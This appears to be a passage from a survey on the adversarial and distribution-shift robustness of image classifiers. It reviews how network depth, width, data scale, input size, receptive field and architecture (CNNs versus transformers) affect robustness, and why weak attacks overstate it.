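Event distillation lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised accuracy on sketches by 4.4, so it improved both effective robustness and accuracy under shift. It also raised shape bias from 21% to 38%. Adversarial training produced the highest shape bias, 57%, but was less accurate on sketches than ordinary training and lost 11 points on rotated hues. This fits the concern that resistance to attacks and resistance to distribution shift depend on different features.

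Two further controls tested whether distillation alone or the loss of colour could explain the results. A student of an ordinary teacher scored 24.4% on sketches and a student of a greyscale teacher scored 25.6%, compared with 28.1% for the event student. The comparison is not exact, because these two controls used a lower learning rate than the event student. The Canny and synthetic students used the same settings as the event student. The Canny student matched the event student on colour and sketches, which suggests that those gains come from edges more than from anything special about the camera.

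Event distillation was the only method that beat ordinary training on all four tests, and Kihara and colleagues base their case for event data on this result. The result depends heavily on the transfer test, where training with noise and training on stylized pictures each scored less than a point below the ordinary network on average. Training on stylized pictures beat event distillation on clean images, sketches and high-frequency noise. Kihara and colleagues also report the better of two runs for each transfer dataset, and they trained each main network with only one random seed.

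A stronger training recipe, with 300 epochs instead of 120 and more data augmentation, reduced the gains. The ordinary network reached 75.9% clean accuracy and the event student 70.8%. The student's lead shrank from 4.4 to 2.0 points on sketches, from 3.6 to 1.8 on rotated hues and from 1.6 to 1.3 on transfer. High-frequency noise still lowered the student's accuracy by less, 21.1 points against 25.3, but the student started lower, so its accuracy under that noise was about 49.7%, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary network.

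On ImageNet-C, the event student did better than the ordinary network on fog and JPEG compression but no better on the standard noise corruptions, and at high severity it could fall behind on blur and pixelation. Kihara and colleagues attribute this pattern to the frequency content of edge maps, whose energy is mostly at low and middle frequencies. Ordinary noise covers all frequencies and so damages the edges the network relies on, while blur and heavy pixelation weaken or break them.

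The evidence on attacks is weaker. Kihara and colleagues tested changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, a quarter of a common limit. Across this range, the event student did better than the ordinary network but far worse than the adversarially trained one. Under the stronger recipe, it had no advantage. It averaged 16.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 16.7%, and 28.7% under the single-step attack, compared with 34.7%.

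The method also worked less well on modern architectures. Distillation improved accuracy under attack in 19 of 30 cases, which covered five architectures, two attacks and three perturbation limits. Ten of the eleven failures came from ConvNeXt-Base and RepLKNet-31B, the two networks with large kernels. RepLKNet's clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.6%, and under the single-step attack at 1/255 it scored 20.7 points below the ordinary version. Distillation increased ConvNeXt-Base's reliance on shape, but its accuracy under projected gradient descent fell by as much as 15.6 points. Kihara and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrinks as networks gain capacity. However, the two networks also differ from ResNet-34 in their kernels and block design, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

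## The case for scaling depth, width, input field and data

Kihara and colleagues suggest that event distillation helps less as networks gain capacity. If so, capacity may matter more than kernels or training images. On this view, the best way to make a network robust is to add layers, channels, pixels or training examples.

There is good reason to expect larger models and more data to help against norm-bounded attacks. Ordinary training only has to put each training image on the correct side of the boundary between classes, while adversarial training also has to put every allowed alteration of that image there. That takes a more intricate boundary, which needs more parameters to represent and more examples to learn.

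Network size is also the baseline for judging other methods. Anyone with spare computing power can train a larger network, so a wider kernel or a new kind of training image is worth using only if it improves robustness more than a larger network would with the same computation.

Most of the experiments on size use CIFAR-10 and measure robust accuracy, which here means accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255. The strongest results use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that misses fewer harmful changes than projected gradient descent alone.

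### Depth and width in adversarial training

This work usually uses wide residual networks (WRNs). WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times as many channels as the basic design. Its blocks form three stages, which work on grids 32, 16 and 8 positions wide.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained twelve WRNs of different depths and widths. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy when trained with 500,000 extra images.

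| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 58.4 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| 34 layers | 58.5 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| 40 layers | 59.5 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| 46 layers | 59.4 | 60.6 | 61.1 |

Increasing the depth from 28 to 46 layers at width 10 added 1.0 point, and doubling the width at 28 layers added 1.5. Doing both added 2.7 points and multiplied the number of parameters by about seven. Over ten runs, the smallest network's score had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, so the overall trend is clear, but small differences between neighbouring cells could be due to chance.

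Adding depth helped more than adding width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have almost the same number of parameters and took about equally long to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 scored 0.7 points higher with the extra images and 1.0 point higher without them.

The extra images helped far more than the extra layers and channels. They raised the smallest network from 50.8% to 58.4%, while the largest network reached only 53.2% without them. A separate classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, picked out likely examples of the ten classes from a much larger unlabelled collection and labelled them.

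The quality of the images mattered as well as their number. When Gowal and colleagues built their own sets in the same way, 200,000 images gave 57.3%, 500,000 gave 59.1% and a million gave 58.9%. They chose the images that the classifier scored highest, so the largest set included more images that were a poor match for CIFAR-10.

Their best network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, combined the extra images with a smoother activation function, a different training objective and an average of the weights over the course of training. It reached 65.9% accuracy against AutoAttack, 6.35 points above the previous record. A network of the same size as the previous record holder achieved about half of that gain, 3.27 points.

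### Where the extra layers and channels go

A year later, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, reported that more parameters do not necessarily help. They started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage, and trained a network for each of the 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage.

Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among the networks with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on how many blocks each stage had. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had half the parameters of WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

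Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the third and last stage raised it. Cutting channels had a similar effect. Reducing the third stage's width from 10 to 4 shrank the network to 17 million parameters and raised its accuracy under a 20-step attack from about 52% to 55%. However, removing the stage entirely lowered accuracy by 2 points.

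Huang, Wang and colleagues then enlarged and shrank this slimmer design while keeping the proportions between its stages.

| Parameters, millions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 4.3 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 17.1 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 38.3 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 68.1 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

Adding parameters clearly helps the smaller networks in this range but has little effect on the larger ones. Accuracy under attack rose by only 1.3 points when the parameter count grew sixteenfold, from 4.3 to 68.1 million. These networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so a lack of data rather than capacity may have limited the larger ones.

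The advantage of the slimmer design shrinks under a stronger attack. The largest network in the table scored 2.3 points higher than a standard WRN of about the same size under the 20-step attack, but only 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack. With other training methods, extra data or the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, its lead under AutoAttack ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 points. Short attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. Gowal and colleagues trained a network that scored 71.1% under a 20-step attack but 60.6% under a stronger set of attacks.

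Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a larger search in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks in the three stages and 512 with different widths, and found no substantial correlation between robustness and total depth or total width. Robustness depended instead on how depth and width were distributed across the stages. The most robust networks had blocks in a ratio of about 2:2:1 and widths in a ratio of about 2:2.5:1.

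They also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. For each network, they added up the blocks and the width factors across all three stages and calculated the blocks' share of the combined total. Robustness rose until this share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. The standard networks have much lower shares. WRN-28-10, with 12 blocks and width factors that add up to 30, has a share of 0.29, and WRN-70-16 has a share of 0.41. A deeper and narrower network built to the new proportions was more robust than WRN-70-16 while using one-fourteenth of the parameters and one-eighth of the computation.

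These findings differ from those of Gowal and colleagues because the experiments varied different things. Gowal and colleagues enlarged all three stages together, which gave small and fairly steady gains. Huang, Lu and colleagues found the same when they enlarged standard WRNs evenly, with accuracy under AutoAttack rising from 51.7% at 36.5 million parameters to 52.8% at 267 million. The two grid searches also moved blocks and channels between stages. That changed robustness by several points at the same size, enough to hide a gain of one or two points from increasing size.

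The way a WRN distributes its parameters makes this more likely. The number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so a 3×3 layer in the third stage has sixteen times as many weights as one in the first. In WRN-34-10, about three-quarters of all parameters are in the third stage, where extra capacity helps least. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of useful capacity in these networks. Computation is a better one because a block needs about the same amount in every stage, as the grid shrinks while the channels grow.

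### What theory predicts about width and depth

Huang, Wang and colleagues explained their result with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input that caused it. A small constant means that no small perturbation can move the output far. For a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights, they prove that the expected constant is at most a product with one factor per layer:

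(√h(j−1) + √h(j)) × σ(j)

h(j−1) and h(j) are the widths of the layer's input and output, and σ(j) is the standard deviation of its weights. If σ stays fixed, doubling every width multiplies each factor by √2, which makes the bound for a 34-layer network about 130,000 times larger. Each added layer contributes another factor, so the bound grows exponentially with depth when the factors exceed 1.

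The effect of width depends heavily on the assumption that σ stays fixed. Standard initialisation methods make the weights smaller in wider layers. With σ² = 2/h, the factor for a layer with h inputs and h outputs is 2√2 for any h. For one common initialisation, the whole bound then grows only with the square root of the width, entirely because of the output layer.

Measurements on trained networks were more useful than the bound. Huang, Wang and colleagues attacked the test images and measured how far each network's output moved relative to the size of the perturbation. Narrowing the third stage reduced this movement and improved robustness. Narrowing the second stage also reduced it but did not improve robustness, and narrowing the first did not reduce it for the network as a whole. The smallest network in the table above was among the most stable, but its low clean accuracy left it with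 the worst accuracy under attack.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile theories that disagreed about whether extra parameters help. They studied how much the output of a fully connected ReLU network changes, on average, when a random perturbation of length up to ε moves the input. For a network with L layers, m units per layer and o outputs, under one common initialisation, they prove that this average change divided by ε is at most a constant times

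√(L³m / o) × e^(−m/L³) + 1

As width grows, the square root increases and the exponential shrinks. The bound therefore rises, peaks at a width of L³/2 and then falls towards a constant. With ten layers and ten outputs, the formula gives about 68 at a width of 50, 137 at 500, 6 at 5,000 and 1 at 10,000. These values are meaningless on their own because the constant is unknown, but the pattern gives a testable prediction that extra width should reduce robustness in narrow networks and improve it in wide ones.

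The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. Under the initialisation above and He initialisation (weight variance 2/m), the bound worsens polynomially as layers are added. Under LeCun initialisation (variance 1/m), the bound contains an extra factor of (1/√2)^(L−2), which falls from 1/2 with four layers to 1/16 with ten, so depth appears to help. This factor arises because a ReLU removes about half of a signal's energy and LeCun initialisation does not compensate.

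Part of that benefit is illusory. Dividing every output of a classifier by ten makes the outputs ten times less sensitive to perturbations, but it doesn't change the predictions or which attacks succeed. Zhu and colleagues also note that the shrinking signal makes deep networks with LeCun initialisation hard to train.

The theorem also assumes that inputs have length 1, that training is "lazy" (the weights hardly move from their initial values), and that perturbations are random, whereas an attacker would choose the worst one. For networks whose weights do move a lot, Zhu and colleagues prove that width always helps robustness, but only for two layers, very small initial weights and the early part of training.

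The experiments matched the predictions for ordinary training on handwritten digits, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10. Sensitivity rose and then fell with width. It rose with depth under He initialisation but fell under LeCun initialisation. The theory therefore shows that width and depth need not have one fixed effect, but neither the theory nor the experiments cover adversarially trained convolutional networks, so they do not predict how width and depth will affect a WRN.

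Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke argued in 2021 for a "universal law of robustness". As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, a network's robustness can be guaranteed only if it has enough parameters. The law does not imply that enough parameters will make a network robust, so it is compatible with a grid search in which many large networks did worse than small ones.

### Scaling laws for data and computation

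By 2023 most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from data. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with 500,000 extra photographs and reached 65.9% accuracy against AutoAttack. Three years later another group reached 70.7% with a network of the same architecture and size, using synthetic images from a diffusion model.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out to measure how much model size and data each contribute. They trained eight WRNs with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss, a measure of error that combines clean and attacked images, with formulas such as

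loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones. The measure of this is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero for a perfect match.

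Training a network with N parameters on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model, where D counts tokens. The multiplier is larger because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image, and a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The best split between parameters and images is the one that minimises the loss for a fixed amount of computation. With good synthetic images, N and D should both grow roughly with the square root of computation, so ten times the computation allows about three times as many parameters and three times as many images. With the worst generator, the best split put much more of the computation into parameters, because additional poor images improved the network little.

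By this calculation, the 2023 record holder was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, on more images. It scored 71.6%, almost a percentage point higher than the record holder, with less than a third of the parameters. This network is also deep and narrow. Its share of blocks is 0.62, compared with the 0.7 that Huang, Lu and colleagues recommended.

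More compute improved robustness less than one might hope. A WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.7% accuracy against AutoAttack, a record in 2024, and 93.7% on clean images. The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy will continue to rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Matching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used.

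To find out why robustness might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each. Assuming the people would have recognised every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four had recognised the original object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Within a limit of 8/255, an attack on a robust network can apparently make a picture of one animal look like another.

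Invalid test images therefore account for part of the limit. Removing them raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

Both estimates are near 90%, but neither is precise. The three people tested were members of the research team, and the images they saw were made to fool a network, not people. The scaling law was fitted to networks far below 90%, and two versions of it give a remaining loss of 0.48 and 0.52. Its prediction of slow progress is more reliable than its estimate of where progress would stop, because slow progress was also observed in the experiments.

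### Model size without a tailored attack

Greater size seems to improve robustness more when the perturbations do not target the network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified after a change. On average it followed

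attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

where the rate is a percentage. Since log₁₀ rises by 1 when the number of parameters grows tenfold, each tenfold increase lowers the rate by 13.4 points. The formula gives 34% for 100 million parameters and 21% for a billion.

These attacks have little in common with AutoAttack, despite the name. There are six kinds: one randomly changes the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, two lay geometric patterns over the image, one manipulates objects in it, and the last two are ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None uses the network's gradients, so the result concerns corruptions, partial occlusion and distribution shift. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as future work.

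A separate fit to the amount of training data gave a reduction of 3.2 points per tenfold increase. But larger models in the sample tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both variables together, the effect per tenfold increase was 12.5 points for model size and only 0.5 for training data.

This is consistent with the large effect of data in adversarial training, because the 36 models came from different developers and differ in architecture, training objective, image size and how carefully their data was selected. A model may learn less per image from billions of loosely filtered web images than from a smaller curated set. The most robust model in the study, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million curated images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were nearly as robust.

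Individual models can also fall far from the fitted line. The formula predicts a rate of 30% for a network with 198 million parameters, but the transformer SwinV2-L-384 scored 16.8%. That 13-point gap is as large as the gain predicted from ten times as many parameters. This predicted gain may not be due to size alone, because the fit mixes designs and training methods, although robustness also rose with size within single families such as DINOv2, whose four versions share one training set. The fit also does not control for clean accuracy, so part of the gain may be the ordinary improvement that comes with better classification.

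Targeted training could compete with size on a single kind of image damage. Zimmerli and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for three more epochs on a mixture of normal and masked images. On images from ten easy classes, covered by a geometric mask, it came close to human accuracy. So did DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters and had seen over a hundred times as many images. The ResNet-50's improvement was narrower than a general gain from size, because it carried over to masks of new shapes but not to masks in new colours.

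### Larger inputs

Enlarging the image gives a network more detail, but it also gives an attacker more pixels to change. The damage from an ℓ∞ attack with limit ε grows with the sum of the absolute derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. For a linear classifier, these derivatives are the weights. If the weights keep the same typical size as the image grows, the sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Standard initialisation instead gives weights of typical size 1/√d, so the sum grows as d × 1/√d = √d.

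Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, credit Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2019) with theoretical and experimental evidence that neural network gradients grow at this slower rate. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, so by the square-root rule, the same change per pixel should move the output seven times as far.

This argument is more about the scale of the weights than the image. Suppose someone doubles the height and width of a picture by replacing each pixel with four copies. A network could average each group of four and proceed as before. An ℓ∞ attacker could change each average by at most ε, as in the small picture, and an ℓ2 attacker would need a change twice as large for the same effect. A larger input makes a network more vulnerable only if training fails to find such a solution, or if the extra pixels carry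 fragile cues that the network learns to use.

Singla and colleagues found a case in which the architecture itself forces the vulnerability to grow. There are two classes, each containing a single image with d pixels. One pixel is 1 in the first image and −1 in the second, and every other pixel is 0 in both. The images are a distance of 2 apart, so a classifier can put the boundary at a distance of 1 from each.

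A linear classifier that must give the same answer wherever the dot appears can use only the sum of the pixels, because unequal weights would make its output depend on the dot's position. The sum is 1 for the first image. Subtracting slightly more than 1/d from every pixel makes it negative, which changes the class. The length of that change is √d × 1/d = 1/√d. In a 28×28 image (d = 784), an attacker needs a change of only 1/28, or about 0.036, compared with 1 for the unrestricted classifier. In a 224×224 image, the distance falls to 1/224.

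The example is linear, but Singla and colleagues prove that certain infinitely wide two-layer networks learn the same boundaries. A fully connected network learns the safe boundary, and a convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the fragile one. Networks of ordinary width behaved as predicted on the two images.

Their experiments on real images agree with the theory but do not isolate the cause it proposes. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, fully connected networks were more robust than convolutional networks that ignore position, and making a convolutional network more sensitive to position improved its robustness. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNet and VGG, which are fairly insensitive to shifts, were less robust than AlexNet and transformers, but these architectures differ in much more than their response to shifts. In a further test with artificial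 data, a higher dimension reduced robustness only when it also brought the classes closer to the boundary, so the number of pixels was not harmful in itself.

Larger images can even help under natural shift, as they did for the convolutional networks of Wang and colleagues on ImageNet-A, where the objects may be unusually small. The extra pixels show detail that the smaller image lacks, and no attacker exploits them. Whether to enlarge the input may depend on whether natural shift or adversarial attacks matter more.

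### How scaling changes the receptive field

Unlike width, depth and input size also change the receptive field, so a result about size may partly be a result about the field.

The size of the change depends on the stage. Each 3×3 layer widens the theoretical field by 2 pixels in a WRN's first stage, by 4 in most of the second and by 8 in most of the third. With two such layers per block and D₁, D₂ and D₃ blocks in the three stages, the field at the end of the network is

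4D₁ + 8D₂ + 16D₃ − 3

pixels wide along its longest path. The standard WRN-34-10, with five blocks in each stage, has a field of 137 pixels. The most robust network that Huang, Wang and colleagues found, with nine, seven and one, has a field of 105. The effective field should shrink more. Ignoring skip connections and treating all weights as equal, its standard deviation falls from 11.4 to 7.8 pixels, on an image only 32 pixels wide.

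Reducing the channels in the third stage improved robustness by about as much as removing blocks did, even though it left the theoretical field at 137 pixels. A narrower field can explain only the gain from removing blocks, so the width experiment counts against treating that gain as evidence that a narrower field resists norm-bounded attacks. Lower capacity near the output can explain both gains.

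By contrast, when Gowal and colleagues compared two networks with equal parameter counts, the one with the wider theoretical receptive field was more robust. WRN-46-15 has a field of 193 pixels, and WRN-28-20 has 109. But WRN-46-15 leads by at most one point, and its extra nonlinear layers could equally explain that lead.

Changes to the blocks raise the same difficulty. Huang, Lu and colleagues improved a WRN-70-16 in four steps while keeping its parameters and computation almost constant. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step attack.

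| Block design | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic block with two 3×3 layers | 56.8 |
| Bottleneck block with one 3×3 layer between two 1×1 layers | 57.5 |
| Convolution split into parallel groups | 57.5 |
| Hierarchical convolution added | 59.5 |
| Modified channel weighting added | 60.5 |

The total gain was 3.7 points, about four times what the standard design gained under the same attack when its parameter count grew sevenfold. The first step removed a 3×3 layer from each block, which narrowed the receptive field, and robustness rose slightly. The hierarchical step gave the largest gain. It divides the channels into groups and feeds the output of one group's convolution into the next, so part of the signal passes through several 3×3 kernels within one block and the field widens again. This step also changes how channels mix, so the experiment does not show whether the wider field caused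 the gain.

Enlarging the input image shrinks the receptive field relative to the object. If the image doubles in height and width and the network stays the same, each unit's field covers half as much of the object's width. ResNet-50's theoretical field of 483 pixels is more than twice as wide as a 224-pixel image but slightly narrower than a 512-pixel one. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, increasing the input from 224 to 320 pixels reduced the field relative to the object by 30%, but accuracy on ImageNet-A still improved. For small objects, the added detail evidently outweighed any harm from the smaller relative field.

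## Whether a wider field still helps under equal training, strong attacks and patches

Early comparisons found transformers, whose self-attention spans the whole image, more robust than convolutional networks. These results are uncertain evidence that a wide field helps, because the comparisons were often between a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a transformer with 86 million, trained on different data with different augmentation. Chen and colleagues' results for RepLKNet also leave doubt, because they come from mild attacks on networks without adversarial training.

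### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with equal training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, reaching clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. They then trained ResNet-50 with parts of the transformer's training recipe to see how much of each difference in robustness the recipe explained.

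Differences in training explained the whole gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under patch attacks. The Texture Patch Attack places four textured patches over at most 10% of the image and searches for the most harmful patterns. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which replaces a rectangle of each training image with part of another image, so its training images included partly covered objects. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix, and 52.4% with the addition of RandAugment, a set of random distortions. With ten patches instead of four, this last ResNet-50 was still 5.6 points ahead of DeiT-S.

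ResNet-50's 52.4% is the best of eight augmentation settings, while DeiT-S had only one, so the lead may partly come from having more settings to choose from. With the same augmentations as DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 48.6%, almost level with DeiT-S. As with the certified patch defences, training on covered images mattered more than the architecture.

Distribution shift gave a different result. The table includes two networks trained by knowledge distillation.

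| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |

The best training recipe closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and a little over half on the other two sets. Distillation did not close the rest, and a DeiT-S trained with ResNet-50 as its teacher was still much more robust than that teacher. Bai and colleagues conclude that the remaining advantage comes from the transformer's architecture.

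That advantage depends on the length of training and the size of the network. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S and the larger ResNet-101 had similar clean accuracy, 79.9% and 80.2%. DeiT-S led by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-A but still led by 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the receptive field, since the two designs differ in their stems, activation functions and normalisation. Wang and colleagues later changed such details in convolutional networks, which then beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet without attention.

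### Why weak attacks mislead

An undefended network can outperform another under a very small attack but lose that lead under a standard one. Bai and colleagues first limited the change per pixel to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the usual limit of 4/255, both fell to 0%. The transformer's lead at the lower limit was real but did not indicate useful robustness. The advantage that Chen and colleagues found for RepLKNet, at limits of up to about two brightness steps, may also disappear at the usual limit.

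An attack can also miss a small change that would fool the network. Projected gradient descent searches for such a change by following the gradient of the classification error, which depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones. If the correct class scores 200 more than every other class, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero and the attack stops. Dividing all the scores by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any predictions.

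AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining four attacks:

- A version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and increases the ordinary classification error.
- A second version that aims at particular wrong classes. It uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a wrong class.
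- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that hurt the network. It uses no gradients, so *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) treats it as a safeguard against defences that merely hide them.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

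Even adversarially trained networks can score much lower under AutoAttack than under weaker attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Another network, trained against a single-step attack, kept 84.9% clean accuracy but scored 0% under AutoAttack. Rankings tend to be more stable than scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that a mixture of single-step and multi-step attacks led to the same conclusions as AutoAttack for nearly all of the training methods and architectures it tested.

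Bai and colleagues also trained both of their networks adversarially. DeiT-S was ahead until they replaced ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that transformers use. The table shows accuracy at a limit of 4/255.

| Network | Activation | 5-step attack | 100-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 38.7 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 44.0 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
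| DeiT-S | GELU | 44.0 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Changing the activation function removed a nine-point gap that had looked like an advantage of attention. The short attack also understated the benefit of this change, at 5.3 points compared with 9.1 under AutoAttack.

### Adversarially trained networks with different stems

Later experiments on adversarially trained networks varied the stem, the part that turns pixels into the first grid of features. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced patchify stems with overlapping 3×3 convolutions of stride 2. This widens each stem position's field from 4 to 7 pixels in ConvNeXt and from 16 to 31 in ViT. They also tested Isotropic ConvNeXt, which follows ViT's layout but replaces attention with depth-wise convolutions.

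All the networks were trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. Singh and colleagues used AutoAttack to test them against the same kind of attack and against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which were not used in training. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, so it can change a few pixels by a large amount.

| Network | Stem | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patches | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
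| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutions | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patches | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutions | 70.2 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | Patches | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | Convolutions | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

Isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT are the closest comparison of local and global layers. With patchify stems, they are within a point of each other on every measure, so attention's wider reach made almost no difference. With convolutional stems, ViT leads by 2.2 points on the ℓ∞ attack and 1.2 on the ℓ2 attack but trails by 1.2 on the ℓ1 attack. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, does best on the attack used in training.

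The tie that Bai and colleagues found between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 did not extend to unfamiliar attacks. When Singh and colleagues tested the same two networks, DeiT-S kept 41.4% accuracy on ℓ2 changes and 21.8% on ℓ1 changes, while ResNet-50 kept 18.2% and 3.9%. A wide field is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since a different stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by about ten points on both attacks. Among the largest networks, ViT kept a clear lead over ConvNeXt even when both had convolutional stems, with 56.3% against 49.1% on ℓ2 changes and 32.1% against 23.3% on ℓ1 changes. At medium size, the two were about level on ℓ2 changes.

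Training again had a larger effect than architecture. Starting from an ordinarily trained network, adding heavy augmentation, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 11.5 points. The convolutional stem added 0.9 points.

Singh and colleagues also enlarged the test images without retraining, which makes a convolutional network's receptive field smaller relative to the object. All eight networks they tested were more robust to ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 at 256 or 288 pixels than at the 224 used in training. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T gained 1.3 points and ViT-S gained 1.2, even though ViT's field covers the whole image at any size, so the change in relative field seems to matter little here. But at 8/255, enlarging the images to 320 pixels lowered the largest ConvNeXt's accuracy by 2.5 points.

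In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the stem's kernel size separately from the overlap between neighbouring windows. They adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and tested them with a ten-step attack. With a 4×4 kernel, increasing the overlap by reducing the stride from 4 to 1 steadily raised accuracy from 31.7% to 33.2%. Without overlap, using 2×2 patches instead of 4×4 ones changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, so overlap seems to have mattered more than kernel width.

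Their largest gain from rearranging the network came from moving blocks and channels between its four stages, which raised accuracy from 30.6% to 33.9% with almost the same number of parameters. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its stages, and the new network has 5, 8, 13 and 1. The theoretical field grows from 483 to 659 pixels by the formulas for equal weights without skip connections, but the standard deviation of the effective field stays at about 57 pixels. The extra blocks are mostly in earlier stages, where each one widens the field less. A wider effective field is therefore a poor explanation for the gain.

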